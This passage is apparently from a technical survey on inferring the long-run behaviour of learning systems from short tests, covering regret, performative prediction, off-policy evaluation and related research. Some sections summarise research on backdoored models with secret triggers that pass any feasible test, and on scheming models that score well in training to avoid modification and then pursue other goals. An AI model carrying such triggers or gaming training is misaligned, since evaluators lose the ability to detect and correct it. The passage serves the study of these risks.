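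### Opponents that adapt to a whole policy

Real tasks have states as well as actions, and a *Markov game* includes both. In each episode, two players act over several steps as the state changes. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) gives the example of a government that learns to set taxes while its citizens respond, perhaps by moving out of state.

Bounded memory is no longer enough here. If the opponent's rule for responding can change from episode to episode, the number of episodes needed for learning can grow exponentially with the size of the game. Even a fixed rule is hard to learn if its responses to different policies are unrelated. With two possible actions, ten states and ten steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, and the learner could not use the response to one to predict the response to any other. Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore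 also assume that the opponent responds similarly to similar policies, and get policy regret of about √T. This is better than the T^(2/3) rate of the switching problem. The proof of that rate relies on losses that keep changing over time.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends the √T rate to games in which the learner sees only part of the situation. The learner keeps a set of models that fit its data so far, and chooses the policy that does best under the most favorable of them. It uses this policy for a stretch of episodes so that the opponent's response can settle. The maximum length of a stretch doubles each time, but a stretch ends early if the data no longer fit the model. Arora shows that the method doesn't work without this early stop.

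No algorithm can improve on the √T rate even against an opponent that never adapts, so under Arora's assumptions, adaptation doesn't change how fast regret grows with the number of episodes. The guarantee also covers an opponent that never forgets completely, as long as the influence of old policies shrinks by a constant factor each episode. If that influence halves each episode, less than 0.1% of it remains after ten.

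The assumptions require the opponent to respond smoothly to changes in the learner's policy, and the learner's observations to reveal enough about what it can't see. This rules out some ordinary behavior, such as that of a customer who tolerates two mistakes and cancels the contract at the third. That response is not smooth, and the customer may never come back.

### Predictions that change their own data

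A predictive model can alter its surroundings without choosing actions directly. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe a bank that predicts a high risk of default for an applicant and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call such predictions *performative*. Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once the model is in use. The model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data it brings about:

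PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ)

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model fits D(θ) better, so retraining on the new data would return the same model.

The simplest example has one parameter. The model predicts a single number θ, and the data have a mean of 1 + e·θ, so e measures how strongly they respond to the prediction. In each round the developer collects data under the current model and refits θ to their mean:

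next θ = 1 + e·θ

Starting from θ = 0, the first batch has a mean of 1 whatever the value of e.

| Refit | θ if e = 0.5 | θ if e = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.31 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 6.11 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 15.9 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 57.3 |

With e = 0.5, the model settles at θ = 2, where its prediction matches the data it produces. With e = 1.1, θ grows without limit. A stable model also exists in that case, at θ = −10, but refitting moves θ away from that value.

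No test on the first batch can distinguish the two cases, since the data and the refitted model are the same in both. Later tests can also mislead if they use data held back from the training batch, because each refitted model matches its own batch. The error appears only after deployment, when the next batch arrives. It is e after the first refit, e² after the second, and so on, so it halves with each refit in one case and grows by 10% in the other.

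Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition for settling down. Let ε be the furthest the data distribution can move per unit of change in θ. Let γ be the minimum curvature of the loss, and β a limit on how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the model or the data change. Repeated refitting converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ/β

and each refit shrinks the distance to that model at least by the factor εβ/γ. For the squared error in the example, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. If it fails, or if the loss lacks the required curvature or smoothness, there are cases in which refitting never settles.

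Developers can also limit how far the model moves at each refit, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes methods for doing so. This helps if the model overshoots. With e = −1.5, full refits swing between positive and negative values that keep getting larger, while going only halfway to each new fit leads to the stable value of 0.4. With e = 1.1, going halfway slows the growth but doesn't stop it.

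The framework assumes that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data. This requires people to respond only to the current model and to finish responding before the next refit. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) notes that the theory also assumes smooth shifts in the data without modeling what people want. That makes the theory general, but it gives a developer no way to work out ε in advance. Perdomo and colleagues' credit-scoring test used real data on borrowers but simulated applicants' responses.

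### Stable models can be bad models

A stable model need not be a good one. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a feature X is either 1 or −1, and the model predicts that an event has probability 1/2 + θX. The true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX, so a stronger prediction moves the true probability further from 1/2. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

When μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable model predicts a 75% probability of the outcome for people with X = 1, which matches the actual rate. The optimal model predicts 83%, but the actual rate under that model is 77%. Its average squared error is still lower (0.183 against 0.188) because it makes people's outcomes easier to predict. "Optimal" here means having the smallest prediction error, whether or not anyone is better off.

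Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close together if the data respond weakly to the model and the loss is strongly convex. Otherwise they can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which repeated refitting converges to the model with the highest performative risk.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that any online algorithm whose standard regret per round shrinks to zero converges to performative stability. This fits the definitions, since standard regret and stability both compare a model with alternatives on data that the model itself produced. Policy regret instead evaluates each alternative on the data that the alternative would have produced, and the best alternative by that measure is the performatively optimal model. A different model, used from the start, might therefore have done much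 better even when standard regret is low.

### Patrols that produce their own crime records

Predictive policing programs use crime records to decide where to send officers, and the officers' findings are added to the records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn. A city has one officer and two areas, A and B. The urn contains a red ball for each past incident in area A and a black ball for each one in area B. Every day the program draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the program adds another ball of the same color.

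If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of patrols going to A settles at a random value. If the process starts with one ball of each color, every share is equally likely, so there is a 20% chance that one of the areas ends up with more than 90% of patrols. The mistake would not show up in the records, because when A gets 90% of patrols, it also produces 90% of recorded incidents, as the program predicted. Every split is therefore stable in the sense used in performative prediction.

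If the rates differ at all, the area with more crime gets every patrol in the limit. Ensign and colleagues give the example of rates of 10% and 11%. How long this takes depends on how the program treats old records. If it keeps them all and starts with 100 balls of each color, the higher-crime area reaches 90% of patrols only after more than three trillion recorded incidents, ignoring chance fluctuations. If it retrains each time on only the latest batch, and batches are large, the odds in favor of the higher-crime area rise by 10% per refit and its share passes 90% after 24 refits.

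For a more realistic case, Ensign and colleagues used data on drug crime in Oakland that Kristian Lum and William Isaac had compiled. They compared the area with the most recorded incidents, 609, with a randomly chosen area that had 7. Estimated drug use was much closer, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day, so the first area should have received 61% of patrols. In simulations where 1% of balls expired each day, the first area ended up with all the patrols.

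Residents also report crimes, and these reports don't depend on where the officer goes. With reports and patrol findings weighted equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the first area about 66% of patrols. The error is much smaller but remains. This calculation assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate.

Their correction discards some of the incidents that patrols discover. If A gets 90% of patrols, the program keeps only 10% of the incidents discovered there and 90% of those discovered in B. New records then arrive from A in proportion to 0.9 × 0.1 times its crime rate, and from B in proportion to 0.1 × 0.9 times its rate. The patrol shares cancel, so the urn converges to the true ratio of crime rates. Residents' reports don't need this correction. The method changes only the data, so a city could use it with software it can't inspect. In simulations with PredPol,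 a commercial program that police in Los Angeles used, the corrected forecasts were noisy but varied around the right share. The noise may come partly from the lost data, since the correction discards 82% of discovered incidents when patrols are split 90–10 and crime rates are equal.

Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may fail if the records misrepresent crime, and cite evidence that crime reporting is skewed by area and type of crime. Thinning the records removes the effect of how often officers visit an area, but not of what they notice or write down there. Ensign and colleagues also assume that patrols should be proportional to crime and don't affect the crime rate. Perdomo and colleagues mention that police presence may deter crime. If it does, crime falls where patrols concentrate, which works against the runaway loop. The corrected program would then learn crime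 rates that hold only under the current patrols.

Random assignment is another remedy. In the urn model, the program can learn the correct rates from data gathered by an officer sent to a random area each day. *Beyond Ads* (Henderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) argues more broadly that public agencies can measure the effects of their decisions by making them partly at random. Occasional random patrols could measure deterrence, provided each assignment lasts long enough for residents to respond. They would divert some patrols to areas with less crime, and the results would still depend on officers recording incidents in the same way everywhere.

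## Proofs about what short tests can and cannot establish

No test of limited length can rule out a change that comes after it ends. Suppose a tester runs a system for H steps. For any system that behaves well throughout, there is another that copies it for H steps and then does something else. Both produce the same test data with the same probabilities, so if the good system passes 95% of the time, its copy does too. Repeating the test doesn't help, and for any longer test there is another copy that changes only after that test ends.

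This argument is correct but less damning than it sounds, because it applies equally to predictions about bridges, medicines and the sunrise. David Hume made the general point in the eighteenth century that past observations imply nothing about the future without some assumption that connects the two. The argument also applies equally to tests of ten steps and ten million steps, so it can't help anyone choose between them. Testers need to know which assumptions would exclude the late-changing copy, and how to check those assumptions.

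Assuming a limit on memory can make a finite test conclusive. To change its behavior after step H, a system needs something that tracks how many steps have passed, such as a clock, a file or a note. Suppose a system and its surroundings form a deterministic machine with at most K possible states. Within K steps it must return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself. By a standard result in automata theory, two such machines with the same outputs for 2K steps have the same outputs forever. With ten bits of memory, K is 1,024, so a test of 2,048 steps is enough. With one kilobyte, K has more than 2,400 digits, so the test would be far too long to run on an agent that keeps notes.

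### Triggers that tests rarely contain

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies systems that change with a hidden context instead of with time. Certain inputs, called triggers, switch on a yes-or-no variable inside the model and make the model act harmfully. While the variable is off, the model's outputs have exactly the same distribution as a safe model's. Triggers make up at most a share ε of test inputs and at least a share δ of deployment inputs. L is the difference in average loss between triggers and other inputs. The testing is black-box, meaning the tester sees only inputs and outputs.

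Suppose the tester draws m random inputs from the test distribution and then estimates the average loss in deployment. Srivastava proves that for any method of estimation, the expected error in the worst case is at least

(δL/4) · (1 − ε)ᵐ

The proof compares the triggered model with a safe one. With probability (1 − ε)ᵐ the test contains no triggers. The two models then give the same results, and the tester has to make the same estimate for both. Their true risks differ by at least δL, so for one of them the estimate is wrong by at least half of that. (This reasoning would even support a constant of 1/2 instead of 1/4.)

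If each random test input has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a trigger, a test of 10,000 inputs contains one trigger on average, but it has about a 37% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) of containing none. By the rule of three, reducing that chance to 5% takes about 30,000 inputs. If every trigger causes a failure and every input in deployment is a trigger, a system that always fails in deployment has about a 37% chance of passing the 10,000-input test.

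Srivastava's results depend on mε, the average number of triggers in a test. When mε is at most 1/6, which in this example means at most 1,666 inputs, the error is at least 5/24 of δL. A test with no failures bounds the failure rate under test conditions, but it does not bound δ.

Srivastava also considers an adaptive tester, who chooses each input in light of earlier answers. In the proof, triggers are scattered at random over all possible inputs, so any input the tester picks has probability ε of being a trigger. The error is then at least (εL/4)(1 − mε). This bound is very weak because it contains ε where the bound for random testing has δ. When ε is 1 in 10,000, the bound never exceeds 0.000025 L. Triggers scattered at random are, on average, as rare in deployment as in testing, so a tester who ignored them would misjudge the risk only slightly. Srivastava acknowledges that a large gap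 between δ and ε requires a deployment environment with information that the tester lacks.

In a third theorem, that information is a secret key. Each input has two parts, x and y, and the model misbehaves if f(y) = x. The function f is a *trapdoor one-way function*, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without the key. Random test inputs almost never meet this condition. In deployment, someone with the key computes the right y for every x, so every input triggers the misbehavior. Under standard but unproven assumptions in cryptography, no efficient tester without the key can tell this model from a safe one noticeably better than by guessing.

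The tester must also be unable to compute f, or they could choose any y, compute x from it and have a trigger. Under that restriction, a plain password would work about as well as the cryptography. A model that misbehaves only when the input contains a secret string of 128 random bits will pass any feasible number of tests.

### How realistic the triggers are

The result about secret keys describes sabotage, in which one party builds a model that responds to a secret trigger and an accomplice supplies the trigger. This could concern a buyer who doesn't trust a developer. The result shows much less about ordinary models, and Srivastava notes that worst-case constructions do not imply that typical trained models behave this way.

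Srivastava's everyday examples are a self-driving car that was rarely tested in snow and then goes to an owner in a snowy region, and a language model that was tested on few toxic messages, although some users send them constantly. Such gaps occur, but a tester who thinks of snow can test in snow, which raises ε for that trigger from almost nothing to one. The proof for adaptive testers excludes this by assuming that the triggers have no pattern anyone could guess. The assumption that the model shows no sign of trouble on other inputs is also strong, since a car that can't handle deep snow probably brakes a little late in slush.

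When a system runs repeatedly, the trigger for a failure may be the history of earlier runs, which is absent from tests that reset the system before each run. If a system fails whenever an earlier run has left something behind, ε is exactly zero in such tests, while δ is 99.5% in a deployment of 200 consecutive runs. A test of two runs without a reset between them would contain the trigger.

As a remedy, Srivastava proposes looking inside the model with a probe that guesses whether the hidden variable is on. Suppose the probe is right 90% of the time, whether the variable is on or off. By Srivastava's formula, a tester would then need about 62,000 inputs from deployment, and as many from the test distribution, to estimate the true risk to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. But a tester who can grade the model's outputs could reach the same accuracy by averaging the grades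 on about 740 deployment inputs. A probe doesn't solve the main difficulty, which is getting inputs that resemble deployment.

### From one-step errors to long-run errors

Under stronger assumptions, short tests can establish a lot about long runs. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved a basic result of this kind, the *simulation lemma*, in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. It applies to a *Markov decision process*, in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. If someone estimates these probabilities closely enough in every state, a simulation based on the estimates gives nearly the right total reward over T steps. The required accuracy at each step rises with T, but only polynomially.

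Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give a modern version and improve it. Let q be the largest share of probability that the simulation puts on the wrong next state. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the simulation has them exactly right, the standard bound on the error in total reward over H steps is

q · H(H − 1)/2

The square appears because an error at one step can spoil all the later ones. With q at 0.1% and 200 steps, the bound is 19.9, the same sum as agent B's shortfall in the invented office example.

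Over long runs the standard bound counts too much, since it adds new errors at each step even after the simulation has already gone wrong. Lobel and Parr's bound avoids this:

H − [1 − (1 − q)ᴴ]/q

| Steps (also the largest possible error) | Standard bound, q = 0.1% | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 19.9 | 18.6 |
| 1,000 | 499.5 | 367.7 |
| 5,000 | 12,497.5 | 4,006.7 |

This bound cannot be improved, because one case has exactly this error. In the simulation, the system stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. In reality, at each step it has a chance q of moving permanently to a state that gives no reward. A one-step error of 0.1% can therefore reduce the total reward over 5,000 steps by 80%.

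The lemma allows many one-step tests to replace one long test. To keep the error below 5% of the maximum over 200 steps, q can be at most about 0.05%. If the simulation predicts a single next state, then by the rule of three, showing this takes about 6,000 trials from each state, all matching the prediction. For 10,000 steps, it takes about 300,000 trials from each state.

These trials have to cover every state that the long run can reach, and the tester has to be able to observe the state. Tests that always start from one clean workspace cover very few of these states. For an agent with a memory, the state also includes everything in its notes and files, so there are too many states to try each one even once. The lemma is useful only if the tester can treat many of them as equivalent.

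### When a run is long enough

If a system settles into a steady pattern, one long enough run can replace tests from every state. Kearns and Singh use a two-state example to show how long this may take. The system starts in a state that gives no reward, and at each step it has a small chance of moving permanently to a state that gives a fixed reward.

If that chance is 0.1%, runs of 100 steps average 4.8% of the eventual rate, and about nine in ten of them earn nothing. The average rises to 36.8% for runs of 1,000 steps and 90% for runs of 10,000.

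Kearns and Singh define the *return mixing time* as the number of steps after which a policy's expected average reward stays within a chosen margin of its long-run value, whatever the starting state. In this example it is about 10,000 steps for a margin of 10%. A tester who knew the mixing time would know how long to run the test, but short runs can't reveal it. If a run of 100 steps earns nothing, the chance of reaching the better state could be 0.1% or zero.

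Discounting removes the problem by definition, because the tester has decided that later rewards hardly matter. Suppose each step's reward counts for 1% less than the one before it, and no reward exceeds 1. The total can then reach 100, and everything after step 461 adds less than 1 to it, so a test of 461 steps is long enough.

### Errors that compound in imitation

Small errors at each step can add up to a total error that grows with the square of the run's length, whether we compare two environments under the same policy, as in the simulation lemma, or two policies in the same environment, as in research on imitation learning.

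In *behavior cloning*, a learner trains on records of an expert's actions to predict what the expert would do. Suppose it errs with probability p in the situations the expert meets. Ross and Bagnell proved that if the loss at each step is at most 1, the learner's total loss over T steps can exceed the expert's by up to T²p. With p at 0.1%, that limit is 10 for 100 steps and 40 for 200. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that a single mistake may take the learner into situations unlike any in the expert's records, where it makes more mistakes. An error rate measured in the expert's situations may therefore be too low for the situations the learner reaches, and a success rate measured in a clean workspace has the same weakness.

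The growth can be linear if p is the error rate in the situations the learner itself gets into. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is then at most uTp, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over right afterward. With u at 5 and p at 0.1%, the limit for 200 steps is 1 instead of 40. If the expert can't undo mistakes, u may be as large as T, which would bring the limit back to 40.

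Their algorithm, DAgger, collects the kind of training data this requires. The learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. A tester can similarly score a system in situations that the system's own earlier runs created.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning can often avoid quadratic growth, which many researchers had thought inevitable. They studied cloning with the log loss, the standard training objective for language models, and counted errors per run instead of per step. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most R times the probability that they disagree at least once in a run, where R is the largest possible total reward. This probability is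 the same whether the expert or the learner is acting, because their runs are identical until they first disagree.

A learner can therefore reject bad policies by checking them against whole runs. A policy that would disagree with the expert somewhere in 1% of runs has only a 0.7% chance of matching the expert on all of 500 recorded runs. The number of recorded runs needed depends on how many policies the learner is choosing among, not on how long the runs are. If R is fixed, the loss doesn't grow with length, and if every step can earn up to 1, it grows linearly. Foster and colleagues ran experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, scaling rewards to remove the direct effect of length. Longer runs did not make the learner do worse.

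Foster and colleagues' result assumes that the expert's policy is among the candidates and that the same parameters govern every step, as they do in a language model. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of recorded runs the learner needs may again grow with the square of their length. The recorded runs are also all full length, so the result reduces the number of long runs a learner needs but does not allow short runs to replace them.

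Later papers show how much depends on these conditions:

- *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) proves that if no candidate matches the expert exactly, cloning with the log loss can do worse than the best candidate by a factor that grows with the length of the run, even with unlimited data. *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026) adds that the effect of length depends on how one measures the distance between learner and expert.
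- *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that with continuous actions, such as steering angles, errors can grow exponentially with length, and that longer demonstrations don't prevent this. For a sense of scale, a deviation that grows by 10% per step is 117 times as large after 50 steps.
- Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, study learners that round continuous actions to a limited set of values. The effect of the rounding grows only polynomially with length if the system is stable and the policy is sufficiently smooth.
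- *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two remedies for continuous control: predicting several actions at once, and collecting demonstrations that explore beyond the expert's usual path.

As episodes get longer, the same error rate per step can lead to losses that stay level or grow linearly, quadratically or exponentially. The growth depends largely on whether the system can recover from a small deviation, and measuring errors only on the expert's own path does not test this.

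### Judging one policy from another's records

Developers often have long records of an old policy and want to know how a new one would perform. Estimating this without running the new policy is called *off-policy evaluation*. A standard method, *importance sampling*, weights each recorded run by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. This weight is a product with one factor per step.

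Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with a fair coin, while the new policy chooses the first action 90% of the time. Each step multiplies a recorded run's weight by 1.8 if the first action was taken, or 0.2 if the second was. The average weight stays at 1, but the average squared weight after T steps is 1.64ᵀ, which is about 141 for 10 steps and 55 billion for 50. As a rough guide, matching the accuracy of 100 direct runs of the new policy takes 14,000 recorded runs of the old policy at 10 steps, or 5.5 trillion at 50 steps. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) call this problem the "curse of horizon" in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*.

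One solution is to reweight situations instead of whole runs. In one example, the states form a circle. The old policy usually moves clockwise and the new one usually moves counterclockwise. Their typical runs look very different, but over the long term both policies visit every state equally often. The evaluator can therefore take single steps from the records and weight only the choice of action, so the weights don't grow with the length of the run.

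In general, each recorded reward needs two factors:

(new policy's share of time in the state ÷ old policy's share) × (new policy's probability of the action ÷ old policy's probability)

Liu and colleagues estimate the first factor from the old policy's records, since nobody has observed the new policy's shares of time. They use the fact that, in a steady state, the rate of arrivals at each state must match the share of time spent there. The method requires a Markov state, a unique long-run distribution and an old policy that visits every state. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) shows that even when these conditions hold, knowing the shares perfectly doesn't guarantee a smaller variance.

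Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation*, worked out how much each assumption contributes. A single long record can be enough if the state is Markov, the rules stay the same over time, the process mixes, and the two policies' long-run distributions overlap enough. Accuracy then improves as the record gets longer. If the rules change over time or depend on history, evaluation over an unlimited horizon works only when the two policies are similar. If they differ by more than a certain amount, no consistent estimate is possible in some cases.

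Agents with memories tend to fall into the harder category. An evaluator can restore the Markov property by treating the whole history as the state, but then no state recurs. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) notes that the ratio of shares then becomes the long product it was meant to replace. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) proves a lower bound on the variance of any unbiased estimate in this setting, and finds that the problem gets easier if different histories can count as the same state.

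Records can also contain every state and still lack the information that matters. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) proves this with an agent that moves along two lanes it can't tell apart. At each step, the agent either continues in its lane or goes through a gate that puts it in a particular lane. The only unknown is which lane it enters if it continues at the first step. At the end, it earns a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 in one lane and 1/4 in the other.

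The new policy always continues, so its value is either 3/4 or 1/4. The old policy often uses gates, and a single gate erases the effect of the first step. In runs of H steps, only a fraction (1/3)(2/3)ᴴ⁻² of the old policy's records have no gate before the end and contain any information about the unknown.

| Steps per run | Share of informative records | Records needed to be right 90% of the time |
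|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15% | 43 |
| 24 | about 1 in 22,000 | 143,982 |

Seven runs of the new policy would be enough at either length. The old policy has at least a one-third chance of being in each lane at every step after the first, so checking how often each state appears in the records would reveal no problem. Similarly, if an operator keeps restoring an agent's workspace to a clean state, the records might include every common situation but not the effects that build up when nobody cleans.

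Jajoo's proof settles a case that *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs* (2025) had left open. But *A Covering Framework for Offline POMDPs Learning using Belief Space Metric* (2026) shows that estimates for problems with hidden states can still avoid exponential growth if the model is smooth in the evaluator's beliefs about the hidden state, meaning that small differences in belief have small effects.

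### Assumptions that connect episodes to long runs

Different assumptions can justify inferring long-run behavior from short episodes, but most work only in combination. Assuming true resets also requires assuming that the policy stays fixed. A Markov state is useful when the tests cover the states that matter, and mixing is useful when the tester has at least one long run.

Bounded memory reduces the number of histories a tester has to consider, and it also made low policy regret possible in Arora and colleagues' work. *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (2024) reports that if a window of L steps is enough and there are A actions, the difficulty of learning a good policy grows with Aᴸ instead of exponentially with the full length. With three actions, there are 27 possible sequences of three steps and 282 billion of 24 steps.

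The checks in the table can show that an assumption is false, but they can't confirm that it holds beyond the test lengths and situations the tester tried. Testers can also start short tests from saved copies of an agent's memory, or use surrogates, short-run measurements that predict a long-run outcome.

| Assumption | What it buys | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| True resets: every run in deployment starts as the tested ones did, with nothing carried over | The expected total for N runs is N times the episode score | Compare fresh runs with runs that follow many others, and look for traces that a reset misses, such as sent messages |
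| Markov state: the recorded state includes everything that affects the next step | One-step tests give long-run totals through the simulation lemma, if they cover the states | See whether adding earlier history improves predictions of the next step, as it did in Dhodapkar and Pishori's data |
| Mixing: the starting point stops mattering after a known time | One run much longer than that time gives the long-run average | Start from very different states and see whether the averages converge; changes slower than the test will escape notice |
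| Bounded memory: only the last m runs affect the next one | Unbroken test blocks longer than m runs are enough | Change one early run and compare behavior more than m runs later |
| Coverage: the tests or records include what the long run will meet, often enough | Tests catch triggers, and old records can predict a new policy's results if the state is also Markov | Log situations in deployment and count how often each one occurred in testing, including sequences without a reset |

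## Experiments on learning systems that shape their own future data

A test that matches deployment at first can stop matching it because the system's outputs change its later inputs. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. The researchers call a change that a system causes in its own input data *auto-induced distributional shift*. Such a shift can also be a system's purpose, as when a collision warning makes drivers brake and so prevents the crash it predicted.

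The theory of performative prediction describes where loops of this kind settle. Krueger and colleagues instead ask whether training will teach a system to cause the shift because the shift improves its score.

### Incentives that training hides or reveals

In their terms, an incentive for some behavior is *present* if the behavior would improve the system's score. It is *revealed* to a learner that would pick up the behavior given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* from one that wouldn't. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. A recommender that learns only from the immediate click can't discover that losing certain readers would raise its score later, so the incentive to lose them is present but hidden. A revealed incentive may also go unpursued, perhaps because the model is too small. A tester sees the same good behavior in both cases, but a new training method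 could end it where the incentive is hidden, and a larger model could end it where the incentive is revealed but not pursued.

To tell the cases apart, Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests", tasks so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals. In the first, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers with a mean of zero, and its loss is the squared error. Predicting zero for both minimizes the loss at the current step. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number has no variance at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, always predicting zeros gives an expected loss of 2 per step. A learner fails the test if it keeps predicting just over 0.5 for the second number, which adds about 0.25 to each step's loss but removes 1 from the next step's, for a long-run loss of about 1.25 per step.

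The second task is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. The reward depends on its current action and its previous one:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. Over 100 rounds, an agent that always defects totals about −50 points, and one that always cooperates totals about 0. A tester who reset the game to a random state before each round would see only the half-point advantage of defecting. The agent trains with a discount factor of zero, so only the current round's reward counts, and it should learn to defect. Defecting counts as passing because the designer wants an agent that ignores its influence on later rounds.

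Learners trained the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, a method for tuning settings such as the learning rate. It trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, overwrites the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best 20%. The losses and rewards stayed the same, and each learner still trained only on the current step. Yet large populations often failed the tests, especially when the intervals were short.

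The method failed partly because, after an interval of several rounds, a learner's score reflects its own earlier cooperation. But it also failed with intervals of a single round. Suppose five learners all cooperate and earn 0, and one switches to defecting. It earns 0.5, so a copy of it replaces another learner. One round later, the copy earns 0.5, but the original earns −0.5. In the round after that, both earn −0.5 while the three cooperators still earn 0, so the method starts to replace the defectors. Each selection uses one round's reward, but that reward depends partly on the learner's past policy.

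Control experiments separated the two explanations. An outer loop that maximized total reward over several rounds produced cooperation, but only when the interval was longer than one round. Q-learning with no outer loop failed in 10 of 30 runs. This algorithm keeps an average of past rewards for each action and usually takes the action with the higher average. When the agent cooperated, it had usually cooperated the round before, and so earned 0. During a spell of defection, it had usually defected the round before, and so earned −0.5. In the failing runs, the two averages stayed close together and the agent kept going back to cooperation. Without a favorable start, the agent learned to defect in every run. But the 10 failures and 20 passes came from the same algorithm with the same settings, so a developer could not have told from the training recipe which agent they had.

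As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. Cooperating then benefits whichever learner arrives next, so it gives the cooperator no advantage in selection. In the unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with one-round intervals, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With Q-learning, all the runs passed.

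They also simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Readers became more loyal to the service if the top article interested them, and seeing a type of article increased their interest in it. Population-based training, with 20 recommenders and selection for accuracy every ten steps, made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also changed the readership and readers' interests faster, and changed their interests more overall. When recommenders were compared at the same accuracy, the method caused extra shift only above 60%, so a trial of weak recommenders would have made it look like the safer choice.

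Krueger and colleagues wrote shift into the simulation's rules, so it was certain to occur. The experiment shows that a training method can speed up the shift, but it doesn't measure how much occurs on real services. Context swapping didn't reduce the shift. The copies of the readership drifted apart, so a recommender faced a different problem each time it moved between them, and without population-based training the swapping mainly slowed learning.

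### Goals that outlast the episode

In the game against a past self, the developers defined an episode as one round, but training sometimes rewarded behavior that brought benefits over several rounds. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The *intuitive episode* is the run that developers choose to score. The *incentivized episode* is the period over which training directly pushes a model to optimize results. Only consequences within that period affect the updates to the model. In one example, 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, and the developers keep the agent that does best in the last game. If an agent can sacrifice early games to do better in the last one, this selection favors agents that do so, even if the developers count each game as a separate episode.

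A model's goal may extend beyond the period that training rewards. Suppose training rewards a model for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. The model might learn to want as many coins as possible in ten minutes, or as many as possible ever. Carlsmith calls the second a *beyond-episode goal*. Training doesn't directly correct such a goal, because the updates don't depend on anything after the ten minutes.

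Two models with these goals can look alike within an episode for two reasons. The simpler is that the same actions serve both goals, since a coin collected now counts toward either total. The other applies to a model that understands it is in training. If a low score would lead developers to change its goal, a model that wants coins in the distant future has a reason to score well now. In an example Carlsmith takes from Evan Hubinger and colleagues, a robot that wants to reach location B goes to A throughout training, because its trainers reward A, and heads for B once they can no longer modify it.

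A goal limited to the current episode and a goal that extends beyond it lead to different actions when a model can give something up now for a gain after the episode ends. Tests with full resets exclude this choice, but Krueger and colleagues' unit tests include it, and testers could build similar choices into longer trials. If a model recognizes the trial as a test, however, its refusal to make the trade is weak evidence about its goal, because models with either goal would have a reason to refuse.

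### Feedback within one conversation

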